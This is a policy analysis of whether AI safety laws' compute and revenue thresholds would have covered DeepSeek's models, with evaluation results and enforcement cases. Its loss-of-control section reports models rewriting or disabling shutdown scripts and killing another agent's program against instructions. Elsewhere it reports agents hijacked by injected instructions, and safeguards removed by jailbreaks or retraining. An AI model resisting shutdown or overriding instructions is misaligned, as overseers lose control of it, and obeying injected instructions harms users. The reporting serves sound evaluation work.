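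R1 also does not show that developers can skip expensive pre-training. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* attributes R1's improvement over V3 to reinforcement learning, but explains that this works much better on a strong base model. A weak model rarely finds the right answer, so it gets few rewards to learn from. The computing power used to train the base model therefore remains a useful guide to what later training can achieve.

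Critics object that a threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it without making their models safer. There is no evidence that DeepSeek did this, and V4-Pro's closeness to 10^25 may be a coincidence. But a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could use the same methods. Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjustments for several of these methods, and applying the adjustments to DeepSeek gives mixed results.

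**Fine-tuning.** They propose that American regulators count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found that its effect on performance becomes statistically significant at about that point. R1's extra training would not count, since it used only about 5% of V3's GPU-hours and an even smaller share of its operations. Yet that training greatly improved the base model's mathematics scores. The 15% cut-off may suit the older methods for which they had data, but it is too high for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

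**Distillation and other reuse of models.** Learning from an existing model can reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of up to about ten. Under the proposal, regulators would take this into account. With the full tenfold adjustment, V3 would count as 3.3 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold but below the American one. V4-Pro would count as 9.7 × 10^25 before post-training, which would probably take it past 10^26. Tenfold is the maximum adjustment, and applying it would require evidence of how much DeepSeek reused.

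The adjustment also matters for V4-Pro's specialists. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the AI Act does not make clear whether reuse counts when the teacher is below the threshold. DeepSeek merged more than ten such teachers into V4-Pro. If it had argued that only the final model's own training should count, V4-Pro could have been just above or just below 10^25, depending on whether the teachers' training counted too.

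A model can also make up for less training by using more computing power when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount for answering usually cuts the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 100. R1 relies on this too, though probably to a smaller extent. Adjusting for this is hard with an open-weight model, because whoever runs it decides how long it reasons.

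A broader draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to match the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Even this test might not have covered V3. DeepSeek compared V3 with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch estimates were trained with 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations. R1 might have come closer to qualifying, but no model was known to have reached 10^26 operations that year, so California would have had nothing to compare it with.

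### If DeepSeek's next model passes 10^26

DeepSeek would need about ten times V4-Pro's pre-training compute to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations. It could do this with a little over three times as many active parameters and three times as many tokens. The number of operations roughly tripled in the sixteen months between V3 and V4-Pro. At that rate, DeepSeek would pass the threshold in early 2029.

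DeepSeek's new funding could bring the date forward. At V3's efficiency, such a run would cost $162 million, about 2% of what DeepSeek raised in its first outside round. Access to chips is a tighter limit than money. The run would take about eleven months on 10,000 H800s, or ten weeks on 50,000. DeepSeek has announced a V4.1-Pro, but V4.1-Flash suggests that the company may prefer improving efficiency to increasing computing power tenfold.

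Under SB 53, DeepSeek would become a frontier developer when it began the training run, and its revenue would matter only from then on. If the run began before the end of 2026, DeepSeek would have only the lighter duties unless High-Flyer's fees counted. From 1 January 2027 it would probably have the full duties. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on that date, so the revenue exemption would probably never help DeepSeek in those states.

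SB 1047 would also have covered the new model at $2 per GPU-hour, but not below $1.23. The EU's presumption would apply to the new model, as it probably does to V4-Pro.

The revenue exemption would matter more for a developer that reaches the threshold before it has much revenue. Such cases could become common, since Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

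## Whether the excluded models were dangerous enough to matter

R1 and V4-Pro took too little computing power to meet the main test in any of the American measures, but this gap in coverage matters only if the models could have done serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues described the models that small developers can build as hugely influential and potentially risky. These are separate claims, because a widely used model can be harmless. A model that scores well on benchmarks may also have few users. Even a capable and popular model may add little to the risk of a catastrophe if people could already do the same things without it.

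### How far DeepSeek trailed the frontier

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, its May update (R1-0528) and V3.1. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software-engineering and cybersecurity tasks. This is weak evidence about how R1 compared with American models in January 2025, because the evaluation included GPT-5, which OpenAI released almost seven months after R1.

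Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, puts R1-0528 at 142.2, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released three months earlier. V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146.5, just below OpenAI's o3 from April. That suggests a lag of more than seven months. But the margin of error for V3.2 (143 to 152) includes GPT-5's score of 150, so the results are also consistent with DeepSeek's claim that V3.2 matched GPT-5.

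CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method comes from school testing. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, it estimates how able each model is and how difficult each task is, using this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI scores models on a scale where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

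CAISI concluded that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as models only two months old. CAISI's task is political, since the White House told it to compare American and Chinese AI. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on them.

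The average hides large differences between fields. V4-Pro solved 32% of a set of hard hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On FrontierScience, a test of expert-level physics, chemistry and biology, V4-Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. DeepSeek may therefore be closer to the frontier in the sciences relevant to biological and chemical weapons than the eight-month figure suggests. However, GPT-5.4 mini, a much weaker model overall, also scored 74%, so the test may be poor at telling models apart.

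In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared V4-Pro with earlier closed models on cyberattacks alone. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models at hacking.

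AISI put the two open models' lag at four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests, and because a model may stall on them either from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to sustain a long plan. It also warned against drawing conclusions about fields other than cyberattacks.

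| Evaluator | Model | What it measured | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | V3.2 | Index of many benchmarks | Over 7 months, with a wide margin of error |
| CAISI | V4-Pro, April version | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's figures | V4-Pro, April version | Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | About 2 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro, April version | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
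| AISI | V4-Pro, April version | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models from any developer | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |

The lag also changes over time, and not always in the same direction. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking has narrowed. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap in general capability had widened slightly since October 2025, when the average was three months.

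### How widely people used the models

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST, though from a low base, since R1 only came out in January. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI think that Chinese open models are pulling ahead of American ones in how widely others build on them. They rely on downloads and on counts of modified versions that other people publish. Neither measure shows how many people use a model, because a company can download the weights once and serve a million customers, and no central source records that use.

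Large American companies helped spread the models. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their cloud platforms within ten days of its release, and NVIDIA's API documentation lists the August 2026 version of V4-Pro. Ramp's June 2026 data on business purchases show that some American firms also pay for DeepSeek's own service.

The largest usage figure is for V4.1-Flash-1017. In the week after its release on 17 October 2026, it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. The Beijing safety group Fangcun AI put its usage that week at about 33.6 trillion tokens, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. That is about 4.8 trillion a day, roughly six times what DeepSeek's own service processed on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures. The number of users was not necessarily six times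 as large, because an agent working through a long task uses far more tokens than someone chatting.

R1 may have been more famous than useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claimed in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. That is probably too strong, since Stanford HAI found that people liked R1 and V3 for being free, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. But Cloutier and colleagues named GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, not a DeepSeek model, as open models that could do serious coding work.

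A model's popularity is only loosely related to its risk of contributing to a catastrophe. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy of a model, however many other people have one. The number of users matters more when attackers target those users. In the 2025 tests, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. If thousands of companies run agents on the same vulnerable model, an attacker can use one successful trick against all of them.

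### Tests of catastrophic risk

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a large number of victims or a billion dollars in damage. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

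The broadest published assessment of a DeepSeek model against risks of this kind is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (26 November 2026). Concordia, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, tested the August version of V4-Pro. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but Concordia says that it agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. In all five areas it tested, Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models.

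**Biological and chemical weapons.** Concordia found that V4-Pro beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make some laboratory work easier for people who lack the knowledge. Beating human baselines is no longer unusual, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting in biology and chemistry. In chemistry, Concordia found that V4-Pro had substantial knowledge but ranked below the strongest models. Benchmarks of this kind measure what a model knows, but not whether an untrained person could do anything dangerous with its advice.

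There is less evidence about R1. Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, said in February 2025 that R1 had done worse than almost any other model in Anthropic's safety tests on bioweapons, because it did nothing to block requests for hard-to-find information. He added that he did not think DeepSeek's models were literally dangerous yet, a remark that goes against his interest as a competitor.

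**Cyberattacks.** Concordia found that V4-Pro can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. SB 53's cyberattack clause covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs an attack himself and uses V4-Pro as an assistant can cause great damage without meeting the clause. CAISI and AISI tested the April version, which may have been weaker than the August version. In *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, it-daily reported that the August version had mixed results on general benchmarks but was impressive at detecting security flaws.

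**Loss of control.** In Concordia's tests, V4-Pro sometimes rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off. It did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In Fangcun's tests, V4.1-Flash-1017 disabled shutdown software 39% of the time after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and 2% of the time when explicitly told to allow shutdown. In another test, the model stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

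These results don't show that either model could escape human control. Concordia found that V4-Pro had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself, or act covertly over long periods. Both groups also noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in normal use. The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that V4.1-Flash was mostly trying to finish its task and had no settled aim of staying switched on.

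### Safeguards that users can remove

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has several ways to prevent misuse. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users and ban them. With an open-weight model, only the refusal training is built into the weights, and people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

DeepSeek's refusal training was weak. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AISI reported that V4-Pro occasionally refused its hacking tasks in 2026, mainly those on reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeat attempts.

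Concordia found the August version of V4-Pro much safer than the April version, but attacks that adapted to the model's defences still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. However, anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave the guardrails out.

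Even Concordia's results without guardrails may not represent the worst case. It tested V4-Pro through an API, so it could not retrain the model to stop refusing, as someone with the weights could. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, but noted that users who host an open-weight model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

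This makes the comparison of 94% with 8% less useful than it looks. The American models in that study included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, so a determined user could remove its refusals too. Refusal rates still matter for casual misuse, because many people who would type a harmful request into an app would not retrain a model. For the rare person planning a mass-casualty attack, the information a model can provide matters more than how often it refuses.

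DeepSeek published its fullest account of R1's safety in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. Guo and colleagues compared R1 with other models on public and in-house safety tests, in several languages and under jailbreak attacks. They rated its built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher when DeepSeek's external risk controls were running. They acknowledged that fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections.

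According to NVIDIA, the evaluations of V4-Pro's August version covered coding, cybersecurity, software engineering and tool use, which is mostly what a customer would want to know. Concordia's assessment provided much of the missing information on biology, chemistry and loss of control. It came out 15 weeks after the August version and seven months after V4's first release.

### The case that the exclusion did no harm

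The argument for leaving DeepSeek out depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. If V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, it added little to what the public had already had for eight months, and no catastrophe had followed from GPT-5. Anyone looking for an open-weight model to attack computer networks also soon had better choices in GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and Kimi K3, released in July.

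SB 53 reflects a similar view, since it is meant to alert the public to serious risks from the "very most advanced" systems. If new dangers appear first in the leading models, a regulator with limited staff learns most by studying those, because followers' models mainly confirm what it already knows.

This argument is convincing for R1. None of the evaluations found that it could give help of the kind SB 53 treats as catastrophic, and the law probably wouldn't have covered the closed model R1 was meant to match either. Exempting R1 would have denied the public some information about a famous model but probably done little other harm.

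How much risk V4-Pro added depends on what one compares it with. GPT-5 is a misleading baseline because OpenAI could monitor its users and ban them. V4-Pro offered roughly the same abilities to people OpenAI would have turned away, so it added more risk than one would infer from the test scores. CAISI also rated V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, so the better open-weight alternatives came only later.

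Using other open-weight models as the baseline causes a different problem, because it can hide the models' combined risk. Suppose five developers release equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk because the other four are available, even though the five together may have added a lot. If regulators exempt every developer on this basis, none of them has to test its model.

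SB 53 partly avoids the problem because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that a textbook or website already explains something, but not that a rival's chatbot does. By this standard, V4-Pro's help with biology could count even though stronger models give better help. However, the standard never applied to V4-Pro because the model was below the law's compute threshold.

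### The case that a few months are not enough

AISI treats the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. On this view, a model behind the frontier is dangerous if it is released before the repairs are finished. A lag of five months is short for a hospital or water company that has to replace old software.

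In April 2026, two closed models provided a test of this argument. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the earlier lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would catch up with them between August and November, but AISI cautioned that the earlier lag did not predict whether this would happen.

The first result came in July, when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 a month earlier. In a separate test with 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Kimi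 K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

Open-weight models were therefore well behind three months after the jump, but one of them could already attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. V4-Pro's August version seems not to have caught up either, since Concordia found that it could not complete an attack on a live target.

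Low prices may offset some of the lag. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only with tasks that V4-Pro can sometimes do. On short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

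A model's abilities can also grow after release, because users can fine-tune the weights for a particular purpose or build better software around them. AISI did not try to draw out the open-weight models' full abilities, and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. A dangerous ability may therefore be discovered only after release, when DeepSeek can no longer withdraw the weights.

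CAISI published its results on V4-Pro a week after the April release, and AISI followed in July. Both came too late to affect whether DeepSeek released the weights, though they could still be used to warn defenders. A biology assessment before release might have led DeepSeek to train the model differently or withhold the weights.

The evidence shows that by April 2026 V4-Pro, a model from a company behind the frontier, was strong enough to deserve testing before its release, especially in biology, where much less public evidence exists than for hacking. It does not show that V4-Pro could contribute to a catastrophe, and it offers little support for the claim that R1 also deserved testing before release.

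California's legislature anticipated this problem when it found that followers' models may one day need further legislation, but the finding does not specify what evidence would show that they do. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it has to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier. Its reviews could therefore leave out the followers' models described in the finding.

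## Whether Western rules could have reached DeepSeek

Regulators have made demands of DeepSeek since January 2025, and the company has met some of them. This partly answers the objection that no Western state could have bound a company in Hangzhou, even with a law that covered V4-Pro. If that were true, DeepSeek would have escaped even a law with no exemptions, and its case would prove little about thresholds.

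### What a regulator needs

To enforce a rule against a foreign developer, a regulator needs a legal link to the company, someone to receive its demands, and a penalty it can collect. If the company still refuses to comply, the regulator needs something it can block.

The link is usually the easiest part to establish. DeepSeek offers an app, an API (which lets other companies' software use a model) and downloadable weights, and all three can count under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, whether through an API, a download or a cloud service, even if the developer is established elsewhere. EU privacy law has a narrower link, applying to a foreign company that offers its service to people in the EU and processes their personal data. Someone who runs R1 on a home computer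 sends DeepSeek no data, so privacy law covers the app and the API but not the weights.

The text of SB 53 on AGORA has no condition about where a developer is based, so the law could cover a company in Hangzhou. A California court would still need jurisdiction over the company, which depends on the company's dealings with the state. Paying customers in California would be good evidence of such dealings, and stronger evidence than free downloads by Californians.

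The later steps are harder. SB 53 does not require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in California, so the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the penalty, might have to serve the papers in China. If DeepSeek did not pay, the state would have to find assets it could seize, because courts generally don't enforce another country's public penalties. The law also doesn't let California take a model off the market.

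### The privacy cases

European privacy law does not exempt small companies from its main duties. Data-protection authorities could therefore act against DeepSeek in January 2025, when it had fewer than 250 employees and little revenue. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces what followed.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that existing users could still use the service. On 30 January it prohibited DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened a formal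 investigation.

The ban was still in force a year later. The Garante had imposed a similar ban on ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, but lifted it within weeks after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and let people opt out of having their data used for training. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

South Korea got much more cooperation from DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator had to email the company because it had no representative in the country. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to other companies, including one belonging to ByteDance, without telling users or getting their consent. On 15 February DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the regulator's request. It appointed a local representative, published a privacy policy in Korean and stopped the transfers. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, four days after the regulator published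 its findings.

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted each market. DeepSeek's behaviour fits the second explanation, since the company told Italy it had no plans to be there. Even so, by mid-February 2025 DeepSeek had added a section on European users to its privacy policy, and in late May, about four months after the Italian ban, it appointed the EU representative that privacy law requires.

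Berlin's data-protection commissioner tried to act against DeepSeek through Apple and Google. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to bring its data transfers to China into line with EU law or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The reports did not oblige them to remove the app, and both left it in their German stores. Christakis and Raj also doubt part of the legal reasoning, because under European guidance a foreign company that collects data directly from users does not "transfer" it in the sense Berlin relied on.

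These cases show that a regulator can reach a small foreign developer that has customers to lose. They are weaker evidence of how DeepSeek would have responded to a law on catastrophic risk. South Korea asked mostly for documents, deletions and changes to data handling, and DeepSeek could comply cheaply after launch. Testing an open-weight model for biological risks costs more and has to happen before release.

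### Bans on government devices

Governments also restricted their own staff's use of DeepSeek. According to Christakis and Raj, the US Department of Defense, NASA, the Department of Energy, Congress and several states prohibited it on official devices or systems. Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic introduced similar bans.

A device ban avoids the difficulties of foreign enforcement because a government can tell its employees which software to use without anyone else's cooperation. The governments mainly feared that Chinese intelligence services could obtain officials' data and that the app had security flaws. A ban addresses both fears but puts no duty on DeepSeek. NASA's ban on installing the app, for example, did not require the company to test R1 for dangerous capabilities, and anyone outside government could still use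 the app.

Christakis and Raj conclude that regulatory pressure kept DeepSeek's market share low in Western countries while its use grew quickly elsewhere. They may be right, but DeepSeek also competed with ChatGPT and other established services in the West, so it is hard to say how much the regulators contributed.

### The representative required by the AI Act

The AI Act addresses the problem of whom to serve by requiring a developer outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The AI Office can send its demands to the representative as well as the developer, or to the representative alone, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024). The representative must do more than pass on messages. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules,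 it must resign and tell the AI Office why, according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*.

Open-source developers don't need a representative unless their model poses a systemic risk. For V4-Pro, the duty therefore depends on whether training took more than 10^25 operations, and V4-Pro is very close to that threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines require developers to count the computing used to generate synthetic data, even data they later discard. The guidelines let them leave out failed experiments and calculations repeated only to save memory. V4-Pro's repeated calculations therefore can't take it over the threshold, though synthetic data might.

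The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. If the true figure for V4-Pro is 1.07 × 10^25 operations, DeepSeek could acceptably report anything from about 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. An estimate at the lower end would put the model below the threshold, and DeepSeek could conclude in good faith that it needed no representative.

The Commission has other ways to bring DeepSeek under the rule. One is designation, and Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* described the Commission as highly likely to consider it for DeepSeek. A developer also loses the open-source concession if it makes money from the model in certain ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these can include charging for hosted access and processing users' personal data, but not offering optional paid services alongside a free model. DeepSeek gives away the weights and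 sells API access, which looks like an optional service. Its free app is harder to classify because it collects users' data.

R1 benefits from a transitional rule that gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025. V4 came out in April 2026 and had to comply from the start.

DeepSeek's privacy policy names Prighter, a European firm, as its privacy representative. This does not make Prighter its representative under the AI Act, which requires a separate appointment. Prighter does represent other model developers under the Act, according to one of its partners, Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but that does not show that DeepSeek has appointed it for this purpose.

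### The AI Office's first demands

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

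A fine alone would probably not compel DeepSeek to comply. The Act caps fines at 3% of turnover, which would be $30 million on annual sales of $1 billion. That is small compared with the $7.4 billion DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round. The Commission would also have to collect the money from a company whose main assets are in China.

The AI Office needs less cooperation to evaluate V4-Pro than to evaluate OpenAI's closed models, because it can download V4-Pro's weights and run its own tests instead of asking for access. It would still need DeepSeek's records to learn how the company trained the model or what risks it had found.

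In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other went to companies that had not published an adequate summary of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

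Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about twenty, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received questions, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), but she did not name the Chinese companies. DeepSeek is an obvious candidate for either set of questions, but neither the Commission nor DeepSeek had publicly confirmed a request by early December.

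Chinese developers have so far shown little interest in the AI Act's voluntary arrangements. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer did. Not signing a voluntary code does not mean that they will ignore the binding rules.

DeepSeek did commission Concordia AI's assessment of V4-Pro, published in late November. Its title calls it a "systemic risk assessment", the AI Act's term, and it appeared three months after the AI Office's requests. European law may have influenced DeepSeek's decision to commission it, but the timing and title are only circumstantial evidence.

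### Copies that DeepSeek does not control

The Italian ban applies to DeepSeek's processing of personal data, so an Italian company can still run R1 on its own servers. Removing the app from a store does not delete the weights from anyone's computer. Microsoft and Amazon host R1 themselves, so their customers can use the model without dealing with DeepSeek.

Huxiu reports that European companies are moving to Chinese open-weight models partly because they cost less. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it switched to V3. Companies also fear losing access to American models, after Washington briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models in June 2026. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware doesn't face that risk, and it would keep the model even if a European regulator banned DeepSeek's app.

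Regulators can easily enforce the law against anyone in California or Europe who hosts or modifies DeepSeek's models, but SB 53 and the AI Act impose few duties on them.

| Role | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts copies of a DeepSeek model | No duty for the models released so far | DeepSeek remains responsible for the model |
| Builds the model into a product | No duty | Duties for the product; duties for the model only if DeepSeek has excluded use in the EU |
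| Modifies the model | No duty unless training passes 10^26 operations | Duties for the model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute |

Because SB 53 binds only developers, a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model has no duties under it. The duties of a host that has also trained its own frontier model are less clear. Under the text on AGORA, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before "deploying a new frontier model", and deploying means making a frontier model available to others. The clause is not expressly limited to the developer's own models. Read literally, it could require such a host to report on a Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 operations, though not on R1 or V4-Pro.

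Under the AI Act, uploading a model to another company's repository does not make that company responsible for it, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* confirms. Responsibility can pass to a European company only if DeepSeek explicitly excludes the EU and the company then builds the model into a product for the European market. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not plan to enter Italy, but V4's MIT licence lets people use the model anywhere. DeepSeek has therefore not shifted its duties to its European users.

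The rule for modifiers is lenient. A third of V4-Pro's training compute is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, as much as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines set a fallback threshold for modifiers that don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. For models with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 operations, which is almost the same amount. At V3's cost per operation, a modification of that size would cost more than $5 million.

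Ordinary fine-tuning and training a model to stop refusing harmful requests both fall far below the limit. A company could remove V4-Pro's safeguards and publish the result without taking on the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission set the limit high so that businesses could adapt models without heavy paperwork. That is sensible for most of them, but it leaves the removal of safeguards uncovered.

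### Foreign and domestic developers

The difficulty of enforcement gives opponents of strict thresholds a reasonable argument. Suppose California had lowered its compute threshold to 3 × 10^24 operations and dropped its revenue test to cover R1. An American start-up that trained a model of V3's size would then have had to write a risk framework, publish assessments and pay fines if it broke the rules. DeepSeek would have had the same duties on paper. If it had ignored them, only the start-up would have carried the burden of complying, and Californians could still have downloaded R1.

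Such a law could even make matters worse if complying with it delayed American open-weight models, because more people might then build on Chinese models that nobody had assessed under the law. Christakis and Raj describe a similar effect in Europe, where regulators' pressure on DeepSeek may increase dependence on American companies.

The argument is strongest if foreign developers ignore the law completely, but DeepSeek has not done so. South Korea got it to make changes within ten weeks, and even Europe got it to appoint a representative and improve its privacy policy. But both cases concerned a service that DeepSeek wanted to keep running. A developer that only publishes weights and sells nothing abroad has much less reason to cooperate.

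Defenders of the California Report can reply that DeepSeek matters as an example of what a small developer can build, whether or not California could fine it. A company in San Francisco could also have a staff of 160, a rich backer and low revenue. The Attorney General could serve that company, sue it and collect the penalty, and whistleblower protections would cover its staff. On this view, legislators should ask what the rules would have required of DeepSeek had it been American.

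This reply depends on whether such an American company is likely to exist. DeepSeek has made that more likely by publishing its weights and many of its methods, and Appenzeller thinks that very small American teams can sometimes raise enough money. But DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's money and chips, and the American developers that have reached the frontier have mostly become large or attracted rich owners along the way. One company can't show how often such companies will appear, and legislators need some idea of that before they put the same duties on every start-up.

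Revenue thresholds also work differently for foreign and domestic developers. In January 2025 DeepSeek could leave Italy's app stores without losing much because it earned almost nothing there. By late 2026 it had business customers in the United States and plans for a stock-market listing, so losing access to a Western market would have hurt it more. Among foreign developers, then, a revenue test mostly exempts companies that a regulator would struggle to compel anyway. A state has power over a domestic developer from its first day, so it gives up more by waiting for that developer's revenue to reach the threshold.

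## Threshold designs that would have caught DeepSeek

A state that wants to use its power over a developer from the start needs a threshold that a young company with little revenue can cross. The table compares the main proposals on four questions: whether the rule would have covered DeepSeek when it released R1 in January 2025, how early the company would have known it was covered, whether outsiders could check the measurement, and which harmless small developers the rule would also cover. The comparison assumes each rule was in force at the time and could legally bind DeepSeek.

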